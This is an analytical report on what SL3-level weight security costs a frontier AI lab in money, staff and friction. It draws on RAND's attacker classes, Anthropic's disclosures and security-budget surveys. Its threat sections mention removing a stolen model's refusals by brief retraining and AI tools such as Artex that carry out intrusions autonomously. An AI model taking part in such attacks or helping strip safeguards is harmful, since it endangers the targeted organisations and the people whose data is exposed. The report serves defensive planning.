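# What basic security costs a fast-growing AI lab in money, staff and research time

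## What a criminal-resistant baseline is

Securing an AI model mostly means keeping control of its weights, the billions of numbers in its calculations that training adjusts until the model does its task well. The weights are stored in files, and anyone who copies the files can run the model. Protecting them takes money, security staff and some of the researchers' working time, and how much of each depends on which thieves the lab wants to stop.

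### What a thief gains

Training a large model costs far more than running a finished one. RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organization in California, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running such a model at less than half a US cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief still needs computers and the model's architecture, which is the arrangement of calculations that uses the weights, but a skilled person might work out the architecture from the weights themselves. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), described what the thief gets as "immediate, deployable capability", with no further research to pay for.

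A lab also can't supervise how stolen weights are used. A customer who uses a model over the internet goes through the lab's servers, where the lab can log requests, refuse some of them and close the account. Someone who has the weights avoids these controls and can remove the model's refusals with brief retraining. Anthropic judged that kind of removal likely to be easy in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025).

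A criminal might use a stolen model to write malware or fraudulent messages, sell it to a competitor or a government, or demand a ransom for not publishing it. There is already demand for AI that nobody supervises. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that attackers were pairing hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Open models, whose developers publish the weights, also make theft less useful, because a stolen model adds little when a free one is nearly as good. RAND listed the availability of comparable capabilities among the factors to consider when choosing a level of security. The case for protection is strongest for a lab whose models are well ahead of any free ones.

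A lab may not notice the theft of a model, because the original stays in place. The thief can duplicate the files at almost no cost, and the lab cannot find every duplicate or switch any of them off. RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. The size of frontier models helps the defender, because they run to terabytes, and copying that much data out of a building takes time and shows up on a network.

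### Five classes of attacker and five levels of security

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including eight senior security staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists. It sorted attackers into five operational capacity classes, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and matched each class with a security level, SL1 to SL5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the definitions in 2026.

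| Class | People | Time | Budget for one operation | Typical attackers | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; capable groups making untargeted or low-priority attacks | SL2 |
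| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 |

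The attacker's budget grows a hundredfold between OC2 and OC3. OC2 covers a lone professional looking for an easy target, while OC3 covers a syndicate that has chosen a specific target and has its own attack infrastructure. RAND also put insider threats in OC3, meaning the risk that an employee or contractor, or someone using their access, steals or damages assets. A disgruntled researcher has far less money than a syndicate but starts with access that a syndicate would have to work to get. RAND grouped the two because defending against each takes a similar investment. The measures overlap only partly, so SL3 includes both sets.

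RAND listed 38 attacks that could help someone steal a model's weights, from cracking passwords to bribing staff, and asked experts to score how feasible each was for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5. It then assigned defences against each attack to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1. Eight of the attacks looked infeasible for anyone below OC4, which is one reason SL3 is much cheaper than SL4.

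The levels are therefore informed judgments about odds. RAND says an SL3 system "can likely thwart" a syndicate or an insider, but the experts were scoring one operation at a time, and the chance of a breach rises with repeated attempts. For illustration, suppose a lab's defences stopped 95 percent of attempts and it faced twenty independent attempts in a year. The chance that at least one succeeded would be about 64 percent.

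### What SL2 contains and what SL3 adds

SL2 is good ordinary corporate security without gaps. Staff log in with hardware keys, small physical devices that protect against fake login pages, and must log in again after as little as a minute when doing sensitive work. The lab keeps the weights encrypted and only on servers, and records every interaction with them in a log that nobody can edit. Its security team can see every device on the network, blocks those that miss updates, and reviews suppliers' security. An accredited outside firm tries to break in before the lab declares the system secure. A qualified team, in-house or external, is on call around the clock to respond to breaches.

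SL2 still relies heavily on trusting staff. The whole relevant development team may have access to the weights, and researchers may copy them between internal servers as long as each copy follows the rules.

At SL3 the lab withdraws most of that trust. People who work with the weights can no longer read them directly. They go through a restricted interface, software that lets them run or train the model and gives back results but not the numbers. RAND described three designs:

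- a set of functions that the security team has reviewed and certified as hard to abuse;
- a secure environment where researchers may run any code they like, with an output limit, meaning a cap on how much data can leave in a given time;
- an isolated network in a controlled room, with no outside connections and no storage devices going in or out.

Certifying functions is harder than it sounds, because even one that reveals a single weight per call can be unsafe. If the function returns the weight at a given position in the file, an engineer could call it for every position and extract them all.

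SL3 also requires multiparty authorization, which means at least two people must approve a sensitive action. This applies to changes in sensitive code, and making a full copy of the weights needs several approvals, including one from a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. One bribed engineer or hacked account can then do much less alone. SL3 also includes an insider-threat programme, with background checks, training in what to report and clear warnings about prosecution. RAND cited a US Defense Department finding that in almost 40 percent of cases where employees were convicted of taking data, people around them had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.

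A red team is a group of specialists who attack a system at its owner's request to test its defences. For SL3, RAND wanted an elite external team with substantial funding, the system's design and source code, and working employee credentials, so that the test covers disloyal employees as well as outsiders. The lab also needs two independent layers of defence, each strong enough to hold if the other fails completely. Testers attack each layer separately, and if either gives way, the whole system fails the test. The test is this strict because a lab at SL3 has to assume that attackers have some access or knowledge it did not expect, such as a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the people who could fix it.

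Some SL3 measures are simply tighter versions of SL2 ones. RAND offered most of the figures below as examples.

| Area | SL2 | SL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Security updates on staff devices | Within 7 days | Critical updates within 2 days |
| Security updates on production systems | Within 21 days | Critical updates within 7 days |
| Copies of the weights | Any internal server that meets the rules | A few centrally managed locations |
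| Machines holding the weights | Standard cloud servers will do | Dedicated machines, shared with no other organization |
| Checks on staff | Training and mock phishing attacks | Background checks for all; extensive screening every six months for those with sensitive access |
| Physical premises | Guards, cameras, visitor logs | Frequent sweeps for intruders, routine sweeps for hidden devices |

SL2 alone would not keep criminals out. RAND left insiders out of its threat model, though it called them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. This gap also exposes the lab to outsiders, because someone who steals an employee's login can do whatever the lab trusts that employee to do. SL2 covers organized criminals only when they are not trying very hard. Assuming they won't try hard is a poor bet for a lab whose files cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to produce, though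 it may be fair for a company with nothing unusual to steal.

The baseline is therefore SL3, which builds on the ordinary enterprise security of SL2. RAND advised labs to have mature measures in place at one level before spending heavily on the next, though a lab in a hurry may have to start the slower SL3 measures early. SL4 is for labs that expect attacks from foreign intelligence services, and RAND expected it to reduce productivity much more.

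### How far the experts agreed

RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. They differed over the details of SL3, with some wanting it slightly stricter or looser and some wanting to add or drop a few measures. Conceptual disagreement began at SL4 and SL5, where opinions ranged from believing that SL3 would already stop every attacker to believing that nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The experts also agreed more about what attackers up to OC3 can do than about what states can do.

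Experts increasingly agreed about insider risk and the value of modern, well-run basic infrastructure, without which a security team can see and control little. They disagreed about measures that restrict researchers, notably how many people should have access to the weights and whether output limits work. They also agreed more readily on which measures to include than on which matter most, so a lab that wanted to save money by implementing only the most important SL3 measures would find no settled advice on which to choose.

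All this is expert opinion. RAND cited real attacks for the great majority of its 38 methods, but it had no record of SL3 systems withstanding criminal syndicates, and it presented the levels as a tool for calibration rather than a formal standard. It was least sure about AI-specific defences, such as filters that detect malicious prompts. The basis for a baseline aimed at criminals is still fairly good, because the deepest disputes are about higher security levels.

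### Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard

Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Security Standard is meant to protect model weights mainly from non-state attackers. In the May 2025 version of its policy, the company undertook to be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal weights, and the attackers in scope included criminal hackers, organized cybercrime groups, terrorist organizations, corporate spies and its own employees. That scope is close to RAND's OC3, and Anthropic named RAND's report among the guidance it would follow. The controls it planned in 2024, which Anthropic (2026) still lists on its policy page, also resemble SL3. They include multiparty authorization, research tools that give no direct access to weights, an insider-threat programme, external red teams and decoy weights to expose intruders. Among insiders, however, OC3 includes a senior researcher with access to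 sensitive systems, whereas Anthropic narrowed its scope in May 2025 to exclude anyone who has or can request access to the systems that process weights. RAND also listed concrete measures, while Anthropic set criteria for the company to show it has met. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, so this definition comes from the earlier version.

### Whether AI is raising what criminals can do

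RAND's classes describe what attackers can do with a given number of people, amount of time and budget, and AI tools are changing that. The best-documented example is Artex, a free program that appeared in August 2026 and steers a large language model through a break-in, from finding weak points to copying data out. The FBI warned that it lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex attacks on many targets at once (Greig, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*, 2026). Some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. The alert also linked Artex to attacks on South Korean financial firms that exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people (*FBI warning*, reprinted by the Salina Post, 2026). The developer withdrew the program in October, but copies and a commercial version kept spreading. On December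 5, the FBI called Artex one example of a broader shift toward largely automated attacks (*Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government*, 2026).

Reported AI-assisted attacks have also increased. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a running public tally, lists 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to November 17. The AI carried out attack work itself in 13 of the 2025 cases (16 percent) and 79 of the 2026 cases (45 percent). The tally includes only published cases, so some of the increase may be due to greater attention. Switzerland has confirmed its first five attacks with AI agents, four of which succeeded, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026).

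The NCSC was less alarmed in November. Martin reported that the agency had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but that the tools exploited no new kinds of weakness and gave typical attackers nothing they could not already get. The tools were also noisy enough for defenders to detect, at least for now, and good basic practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks the agency had seen. On this account, AI makes ordinary criminals' attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough, and these attacks mostly harm organizations with gaps in their SL2 defenses.

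A week later the NCSC sounded more concerned, after two AI models had solved the hardest hacking exercise built by Britain's AI Security Institute, one with no deliberately planted flaw. The NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability" and urged organizations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). If criminals get tools that find new flaws unaided, a lab can no longer assume that only well-funded teams will attack with zero-days.

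The aim of SL3 has not changed, but meeting it takes more as AI agents let a lone hacker do work that used to take a team. Patching, for example, already has to be faster than in RAND's 2024 examples, which gave an SL3 lab two days for critical updates on staff devices and seven on production systems. Defenders also have AI, but the NCSC's David Chismon expects attackers to benefit more in the short term because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. A cost estimate based on RAND's 2024 list is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

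### Three kinds of cost

The baseline requires money and staff, and it adds friction to the lab's work. The money pays for security software, dedicated machines, guards, background checks, outside testers and an elite red team with substantial funding.

Staff means the people who work on security. Their pay should be counted only once, under money, but a lab also has to track headcount because it can have the money for salaries and still fail to fill the posts. RAND's SL3 team must have at least two dozen people or 5 percent of the lab's headcount, whichever is larger, and include someone with hands-on experience of state-level hackers.

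Friction is the lost work time, delay and reduced flexibility that security controls impose on everyone else. It includes the time a researcher spends waiting for a second approval or rewriting a tool that can no longer read the weights directly, and it doesn't appear on any invoice. RAND acknowledged that security review of sensitive actions at SL3 may cause significant delay. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who drew up parallel levels for protecting research ideas instead of weights, expected the first two levels to interfere little with daily work and the third to bring noticeable constraints.

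## What industry budget ratios imply for an AI lab

Industry budget ratios give an AI lab little guidance on how much security will cost, because the estimate depends so heavily on which ratio the lab chooses. The method, called benchmarking, takes what other companies spend on security and scales it to the size of the lab. It is quick and needs only a few numbers from the accounts, and security chiefs often rely on it when they ask their boards for money. For a company with Anthropic's revenue and computing costs and a few thousand employees, common ratios give anything from about $11 million a year to nearly $2 billion.

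Companies use three main ratios:

- **Share of revenue** is the security budget divided by annual sales. A company that uses it assumes that the more it sells, the more it has to protect.
- **Share of IT spending** is the security budget divided by everything the company spends on computers, software, networks and the people who run them. The assumption here is that more systems need more defending.
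- **Spending per employee** is the security budget divided by headcount. Each employee brings devices, accounts and another possible way in.

Revenue, IT spending and headcount tend to grow together at an ordinary company, so it matters less which one the security budget is measured against. A frontier AI lab has enormous computing costs and few employees for its revenue, and some labs have hardly any revenue.

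### What companies report spending

The *2025 Security Budget Summary Report* found that companies' security budgets averaged 0.69 percent of revenue and 10.9 percent of IT spending. It draws on an annual survey of security chiefs by IANS, an American firm that sells them research and advice, and Artico Search, a recruitment firm. Between April and August 2025, 587 security chiefs reported their own companies' figures. According to IANS, the companies spanned many sizes, industries and regions.

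| Year | Share of revenue | Share of IT spending | Average budget growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.50% | 8.6% | – |
| 2021 | 0.49% | 9.9% | 16% |
| 2022 | 0.48% | 9.9% | 17% |
| 2023 | 0.63% | 11.6% | 6% |
| 2024 | 0.69% | 11.9% | 8% |
| 2025 | 0.69% | 10.9% | 4% |

Security budgets grew in 2025, but IT spending grew faster, so security's share of IT spending fell. IANS and Artico Search thought AI and cloud infrastructure had probably driven a rebound in IT spending.

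Large companies showed the same pattern. IANS's *Large Enterprise CISOs Face Budget and Expectations Disconnect* (2026) covers 355 security chiefs at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue. Their budgets grew 5 percent in 2025, down from 8 percent the year before, and security's share of IT spending fell because so much of the new money went to AI and other infrastructure.

The next edition of the main survey, published in September 2026, covered 500 American security executives. Their budgets grew by 5 percent on average, but median growth was zero (Hinton, 2026, *AI Security Spending Takes Priority. Most Budgets Stay Flat Or Shrink*). About 45 percent had flat budgets and another 10 percent had cuts.

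Growth varied more by type of owner. Budgets grew by an average of 14 percent at venture-backed companies, the group most like a young AI lab, compared with 10 percent at companies owned by private equity and 1 percent at government and nonprofit organizations. Muncaster (2026) reported in *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline* that 71 percent of the venture-backed companies had raised their budgets, against 52 percent of listed ones. In the 2025 survey, average growth stayed above 5 percent in financial services, insurance and technology. These growth rates don't show how much companies spend, so they cannot replace the average ratios.

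### How far to trust the figures

Such ratios can be rough. In a separate survey in December 2025, IANS and RH-ISAC, the group through which retailers, hotels and restaurants share information about threats, questioned 201 security chiefs in those industries (RH-ISAC and IANS, 2026). On average, respondents put security at 0.75 percent of revenue and 5.8 percent of IT spending, and IT spending at 3.9 percent of revenue. The last two figures imply that security is about 0.23 percent of revenue, less than a third of the 0.75 percent that respondents reported.

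Those three averages are inconsistent. If a retailer spends $3.90 of every $100 in sales on IT and 75 cents on security, security equals 19 percent of its IT spending, more than three times the reported share. RH-ISAC and IANS acknowledged the mismatch in a footnote. Respondents may have estimated their answers, and they chose from ranges, so the averages rely on the midpoint of each range. The averages for the two IT questions also exclude answers of "more than 10 percent," because that range has no midpoint.

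The retail average is also higher than what most of these companies spend. Of the respondents, 53 percent chose the lowest range, up to 0.5 percent of revenue, and a minority of heavier spenders raised the average.

Avasant's *IT Security Making Up More of the IT Budget* (2025) put security at around 7 percent of IT budgets, up from about 2 percent a decade earlier. For a company with a $1 billion IT budget, the three published shares would mean spending $58 million, $70 million or $109 million on security.

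Some of the spread probably comes from differences in what companies count as security spending. One retail security chief told RH-ISAC and IANS that they had saved money by moving costs to other departments, though the work continued. Hinton reported that in the 2026 edition of the main survey, 38 percent of organizations paid for AI from IT, data or innovation budgets instead of the security budget. Two companies with the same defences could therefore report quite different ratios.

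IANS and Artico Search offer their benchmarks partly to help security chiefs argue for larger budgets, and the data comes from security chiefs, who therefore have an interest in the results. This doesn't make the figures wrong, but they are self-reported, not audited. They are good enough to distinguish a $50 million budget from a $500 million one, but not a $400 million budget from a $500 million one.

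### What AI developers disclose

An outsider needs a lab's revenue, IT spending and headcount to apply the ratios. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 to sell shares to the public, disclosed much of the company's finances. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure, or 55 cents per dollar of revenue.

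*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's funds at $131 billion and its commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion. It cites Bloomberg for third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion. Fortune (November 2026), in "Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...", reported a rounded $17 billion from a later filing, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million for the quarter, so its costs were only slightly higher than its revenue.

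Company accounts seldom list security spending separately. They usually group costs by purpose, such as research, sales or administration, and security salaries and software are spread across several of those groups. Since 2023, US rules have required listed companies to describe in their annual reports how they manage cyber risk and who oversees the work, but not how much they spend on it. The rules apply to Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, and to Anthropic, OpenAI or SpaceX (the owner of xAI) once their shares trade publicly, but not to labs that stay private.

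An outsider therefore can't count on finding a lab's security budget in its filings, and has to estimate it from the totals the lab publishes.

### What the revenue ratio gives

At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would bring in $68 billion a year. Spending 0.69 percent of that on security would come to about $470 million a year, and the retail survey's 0.75 percent would come to $510 million.

Both figures may be high for a company of this size, because large companies seem to spend a smaller share of their revenue on security. *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending* (Jones, 2026) reported that budgets in the 2026 survey ranged from about $1 million at companies with revenue of $100 million or less to more than $30 million at those with over $10 billion. A $1 million budget is 1 percent of $100 million, while $30 million is 0.3 percent of $10 billion. At 0.3 percent, Anthropic's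 budget would be about $200 million. This is a rough inference, because the largest companies' revenue and budgets have no stated upper limit.

A bigger difficulty is that Anthropic's revenue is growing so fast. Its half-year total and its growth of about 45 percent in the third quarter imply revenue of roughly $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second. The same ratio would therefore give a budget about 2.5 times as large for the second quarter as for the first.

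| Quarter | Revenue | Annualized revenue | Security budget at 0.69% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | $1.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $39 million |
| First quarter of 2026 (estimate) | $4.7 billion | $19 billion | $130 million |
| Second quarter of 2026 (estimate) | $11.6 billion | $46 billion | $320 million |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | $68 billion | $470 million |

Suppose a lab with this revenue had set its security budget at the industry average ratio in the autumn of 2025, or $39 million, and then raised it by 14 percent, the average increase for venture-backed companies in 2026. A year later its budget would be $44 million, which is less than 0.07 percent of its revenue and a tenth of the average ratio.

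A lab can reasonably spend more on security as its revenue rises, because it is probably a better-known target and its models may be worth more to a thief. But a twelvefold rise in revenue doesn't require twelve times as much security. For example, a research interface that hides the weights costs about the same to design whether the model behind it earns $1 billion or $10 billion.

A revenue ratio is more dangerous when it sets the security budget too low. A lab that waits for revenue before paying for security will be underprotected in the months after it has trained a valuable model, when customers have only begun to pay for it. A lab that followed the ratio would also cut its defences after a bad quarter, even though its weights would be just as easy to copy as before.

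### What the IT ratio gives

Most companies' IT spending goes on things like laptops, business software, servers and networks. An AI lab also buys or rents huge numbers of specialized chips to train its models and run them for customers. A security budget calculated as a percentage of the lab's IT spending therefore depends mainly on whether those chips count as IT.

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense in the first half of 2026 was equivalent to $17.9 billion a year. If it does count, a security budget of 10.9 percent would be $1.95 billion a year, and the retail survey's 5.8 percent would be about $1 billion. These estimates may be low for late 2026, since Anthropic blamed its third-quarter loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts.

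On the same half-year figures, the revenue ratio gives $225 million, about a ninth of what the IT ratio gives. The gap arises because the lab spends an unusually large share of its revenue on computing. Anthropic spent 55 percent of its revenue on compute and infrastructure, while dividing the 2025 survey's revenue ratio by its IT ratio suggests that the average company spends around 6 percent on IT.

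If IT spending excludes AI compute, the implied security budget falls by a factor of more than a hundred. Suppose Anthropic has 5,000 employees and spends $20,000 a year on ordinary IT for each of them. Its IT spending would be $100 million and its security budget $11 million. With 10,000 employees at $30,000 each, the security budget would still be only $33 million.

There is a good argument for counting compute in the budget, because the machines that train and run the models hold the weights, which are what the lab most needs to protect. The dedicated machines and restricted interface of SL3 also make a large computing cluster more expensive to run.

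The compute bill is a poor measure of how much protection the cluster needs. Most of the money pays for chips, buildings and electricity. Doubling the number of identical servers in a hall doesn't double the guards at the door or the work of reviewing the software they share. A new site or cloud provider adds more security work than extra machines at an existing one. The rent a lab pays a cloud provider also covers part of the provider's own security, so applying the full industry ratio to that rent would count some protection twice.

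Ordinary companies' behaviour supports leaving out at least part of the compute. When they spent more on AI and cloud infrastructure in 2025, they did not raise security spending in proportion, which is why the ratio of security to IT spending fell. Counting everything would also give Anthropic an unreasonably large security budget. Applying 10.9 percent to its $800 billion in future commitments gives $87 billion over the life of the contracts, or about two-thirds of the funds the company has on hand.

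A more sensible base would lie in between, perhaps including the software, networks and staff that run the clusters but excluding the chips and power. But no survey has measured security spending as a share of such a base, so a lab would have nothing to compare its own share with.

### What spending per employee gives

Headcount is a better guide to some security costs, such as hardware login keys, background checks and software for managing laptops. The surveys' averages do not include security spending per employee, but we can estimate it from the revenue ratio. Assuming sales of $400,000 per employee, a plausible figure for an established business, a company that spent 0.69 percent of its revenue on security would spend $2,760 per employee.

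At that rate, a lab with 5,000 employees would have a security budget of about $14 million. RAND's minimum for SL3 is a security team of 5 percent of headcount, which would be 250 people at this lab. The budget would allow $55,000 per team member, which would have to cover pay, tools, guards and outside testing. That is far too little to hire experienced security engineers in the United States, let alone an elite red team.

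The ratio doesn't work for an AI lab because each employee can be responsible for, or have access to, far more than an employee at an ordinary company. With 5,000 people and $68 billion in revenue, the lab would bring in $13.6 million per employee, 34 times as much as the ordinary company.

### A lab with little revenue

The revenue ratio gives far too small a budget for a lab that has raised a lot of money but sells almost nothing. Suppose a lab has 500 employees, spends $2 billion a year, $1.5 billion of it on compute, and has revenue of $20 million. At 0.69 percent of revenue, its security budget would be $138,000. That might not cover the full cost of one senior security engineer, while RAND's minimum for a lab of this size is 25 people.

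A simple fix is to apply the 0.69 percent to total costs instead of revenue. This is a fair approximation because the two are usually close at an established company. The change makes little difference for Anthropic, whose costs and revenue were nearly equal in the third quarter of 2026. For the lab with little revenue, it raises the security budget a hundredfold, to $14 million.

The table shows the results for both labs. Anthropic's headcount is again an assumed 5,000. Its compute figure comes from the first half of 2026, and its revenue and total costs come from the third quarter.

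| Ratio | Anthropic | Illustrative lab with little revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69% of revenue | $470 million | $138,000 |
| 0.69% of total costs | $485 million | $14 million |
| 10.9% of AI compute | $1.95 billion | $164 million |
| 10.9% of ordinary IT, at $20,000 per employee | $11 million | $1.1 million |
| $2,760 per employee | $14 million | $1.4 million |

The total-cost ratio is the most stable of these, because a lab has to spend heavily before it has a model worth stealing. But it still depends on the price of chips. If the lab's cloud provider raised its prices by half, the ratio would give a larger security budget even though the lab had no more to protect.

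### Why average spending is not a safe target

Even a ratio that suited AI labs would only show what other companies spend. The surveys did not test whether that spending kept attackers out, and only 11 percent of the security chiefs in the 2025 survey said they had enough staff.

The reasons companies give for changing their security budgets include risk, but also have a lot to do with what they can afford. Among security chiefs with growing budgets in 2026, 48 percent cited greater business or operational risk. Among those with shrinking budgets, 78 percent cited company-wide cost-cutting, according to Hinton. The survey report, which Muncaster quoted, named ownership and financial performance as the most important organizational factors in budget growth. In retail and hospitality, 37 percent of those expecting a larger budget cited company growth, and 7 percent cited an incident or breach.

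Higher spending also doesn't reliably improve security, at least not quickly. Between 2024 and 2025, average security spending among the companies in the retail survey rose from 0.57 to 0.75 percent of revenue, but their average scores on a widely used US government framework for rating security programmes did not change. This is better evidence that a budget ratio can't replace a test of the defences than that the spending was wasted. The evidence of waste is weak because new controls can take more than a year to show results and price increases may have absorbed some of the money.

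The averages also come from companies with different things to protect. A retailer may lose customer records or have to close its shops for a week, and both can be very expensive, but it seldom owns a single asset as costly and as easy to copy as a frontier model's weights. An average security budget might pay for something like SL2 at a typical company, but there is no reason to expect it to pay for SL3.

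Once a lab has worked out what its controls and staff will cost, its management can still use a ratio to help judge whether the total is large for a business of its size. A security budget of $470 million would be more than fifteen times $30 million, the bottom of the 2026 survey's range for the largest companies, but less than 3 percent of what Anthropic was spending on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026.

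## How many security staff the baseline needs

RAND's minimum for an SL3 security team is 24 people or 5 percent of headcount, whichever is larger. This is firmer than the budget ratios because it doesn't depend on revenue or the price of chips. The two minimums are equal at 480 employees. A smaller lab still needs 24 people, so security staff must make up more than 5 percent of its employees.

| Employees | Minimum security staff | Security share |
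|---|---|---|
| 50 | 24 | 48% |
| 200 | 24 | 12% |
| 480 | 24 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| 2,000 | 100 | 5% |
| 5,000 | 250 | 5% |

A lab of 200 would need about one security specialist for every seven other employees. At a lab of 50, nearly half the company would work on security, which is hard to imagine at a start-up. RAND wrote of the team's "capacity", so contractors could arguably count towards it.

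RAND puts SL4 at about 100 security staff, half the workforce of a 200-person lab. A lab with more than 2,000 employees already needs more than 100 security staff at SL3, so the main difference in staffing there between the two levels is skill. SL3 requires only one person with experience of state-level hacking, in attack or defence. SL4 requires at least ten, with experience of both, as well as experts who can find major zero-days themselves.

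Headcount is only a rough guide to the amount of security work. Every employee adds accounts and devices to protect, and is one more person a thief could trick or bribe. But under the 5 percent rule, a lab would add 50 security staff if it hired 1,000 salespeople with no access to the weights, and only two or three if it hired 50 researchers who use the weights every day.

### What 24 people would do

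Much of the work at SL3 is the same whether the lab has 100 employees or 400, which is a good reason to set a fixed minimum number of security staff. The split below is an illustration based on the tasks RAND listed for SL3 and the levels below it.

| Work | Examples | People |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting and responding to intrusions | Checking alerts at all hours, reading samples of the weight-access logs | 5 |
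| Controlling access to the weights | Building restricted interfaces, managing encryption keys, reviewing sensitive actions | 6 |
| Protecting devices, networks and cloud systems | Installing updates quickly, tracking all software, removing unneeded permissions | 4 |
| Testing the defences | Trying to break in continuously, setting up decoy weights | 3 |
| Managing insider threats | Screening staff every six months, investigating reports | 3 |
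| Suppliers, buildings and training | Reviewing vendors, arranging sweeps for hidden devices, teaching staff | 2 |
| Leadership | Setting priorities, approving copies of the weights | 1 |

Five people are barely enough to keep one person on duty at all times. A year has 8,760 hours, and someone who works 40 hours a week for 46 weeks covers 1,840 of them, so covering every hour takes 4.8 people. Keeping two people on duty would take ten, or more than 40 percent of the team.

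A lab can hire an outside firm to cover only some of the security work on nights and weekends. RAND's SL3 rules bar third-party services from accessing the weights and require any supplier whose staff could reach sensitive material to be as secure as the lab itself. A contractor could monitor laptops and office accounts overnight while the lab's own staff handled alerts about the weights.

Some controls, such as security reviews of sensitive actions, also create ongoing work. If 50 researchers each requested two reviews a day and each review took 15 minutes, the reviews would take 25 hours a day, which is more than three people's full working time.

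The table doesn't include guards. RAND suggested sweeping the premises for intruders as often as every hour, and keeping one guard on patrol around the clock would take about five more people per site. Labs can hire a professional security firm for this.

### What AI developers have published

Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) reports that around 8 percent of the company's employees worked in "security-adjacent areas" in May 2024. The company called this part of a "surge of effort" to defend against non-state attackers, and expected the share to grow as its models became more valuable to thieves.

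Anthropic did not define this category, but it is probably broader than a security team. It could include engineers who build login systems, IT staff who manage laptops, or researchers who adapt their tools to the new controls. If one in three people in the category worked outside the security team, Anthropic's security share was about 5.3 percent, just above RAND's minimum.

The number of people behind the 8 percent is also uncertain, because Anthropic was growing fast. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in November 2024 that the company had grown from about 300 to 950 people in less than a year, according to Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm. Eight percent would be about 24 people at the start of that period and 76 at the end. By February 2026 Anthropic had roughly 2,000 employees, according to the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026).

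The table applies both percentages to Anthropic's headcount as it grew. The resulting figures are not counts of its actual security staff. The last row uses the headcount assumed in the budget estimates.

| Date | Employees | RAND's minimum for SL3 | At 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the 2024 expansion | About 300 | 24 | 24 |
| November 2024 | About 950 | 48 | 76 |
| 2025 | 1,097 | 55 | 88 |
| February 2026 | About 2,000 | 100 | 160 |
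| Late 2026 (assumed) | 5,000 | 250 | 400 |

*年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, gives more recent figures on recruitment from Revelio Labs, which collects data on jobs. Revelio counted 33 recruitments for insider-risk work at Anthropic in 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and 9 in 2024. OpenAI's count rose from 9 to 22 in a year. These figures cover only one part of security and don't show how large the teams are, but they suggest that both labs are quickly expanding their insider-risk work.

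The share of staff who work on security is harder to compare at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, where the AI lab is part of a much larger company. Alphabet's security staff protect email and online advertising as well as AI models, so their share of Alphabet's workforce is a poor guide to how many people protect the model weights. A useful count would include the specialists assigned to the lab and some fraction of the shared teams.

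### How this compares with ordinary companies

RAND's 5 percent is probably several times the share of employees who work in security at an ordinary company. A company with sales of $400,000 per employee and an average security budget would spend $2,760 per employee on security. IANS and Artico Search found that companies spend 39 percent of their security budgets on staff, which here is about $1,080 per employee. If each security specialist costs $200,000 a year, including benefits and overhead, that would pay for roughly five specialists per 1,000 employees, or 0.5 percent.

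Banks and technology companies often have higher sales per employee. With sales of $1 million per employee and a cost of $250,000 per specialist, the same calculation gives a security team of about 1.1 percent of employees. This estimate still assumes an average security budget and leaves out the 12 percent of security spending that goes to outsourcing. A bank that spends an above-average share of its revenue on security would have a larger team.

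Few security chiefs think their own teams are large enough. Besides the 11 percent who said they had enough staff, the 2025 survey found 37 percent who said their teams were stretched thin and 53 percent who said they were understaffed. The answers varied with the size of the team:

| Security team | Adequately staffed | Stretched thin | Understaffed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 people | 6% | 23% | 72% |
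| 10 to 50 | 10% | 43% | 47% |
| 50 to 99 | 23% | 49% | 29% |
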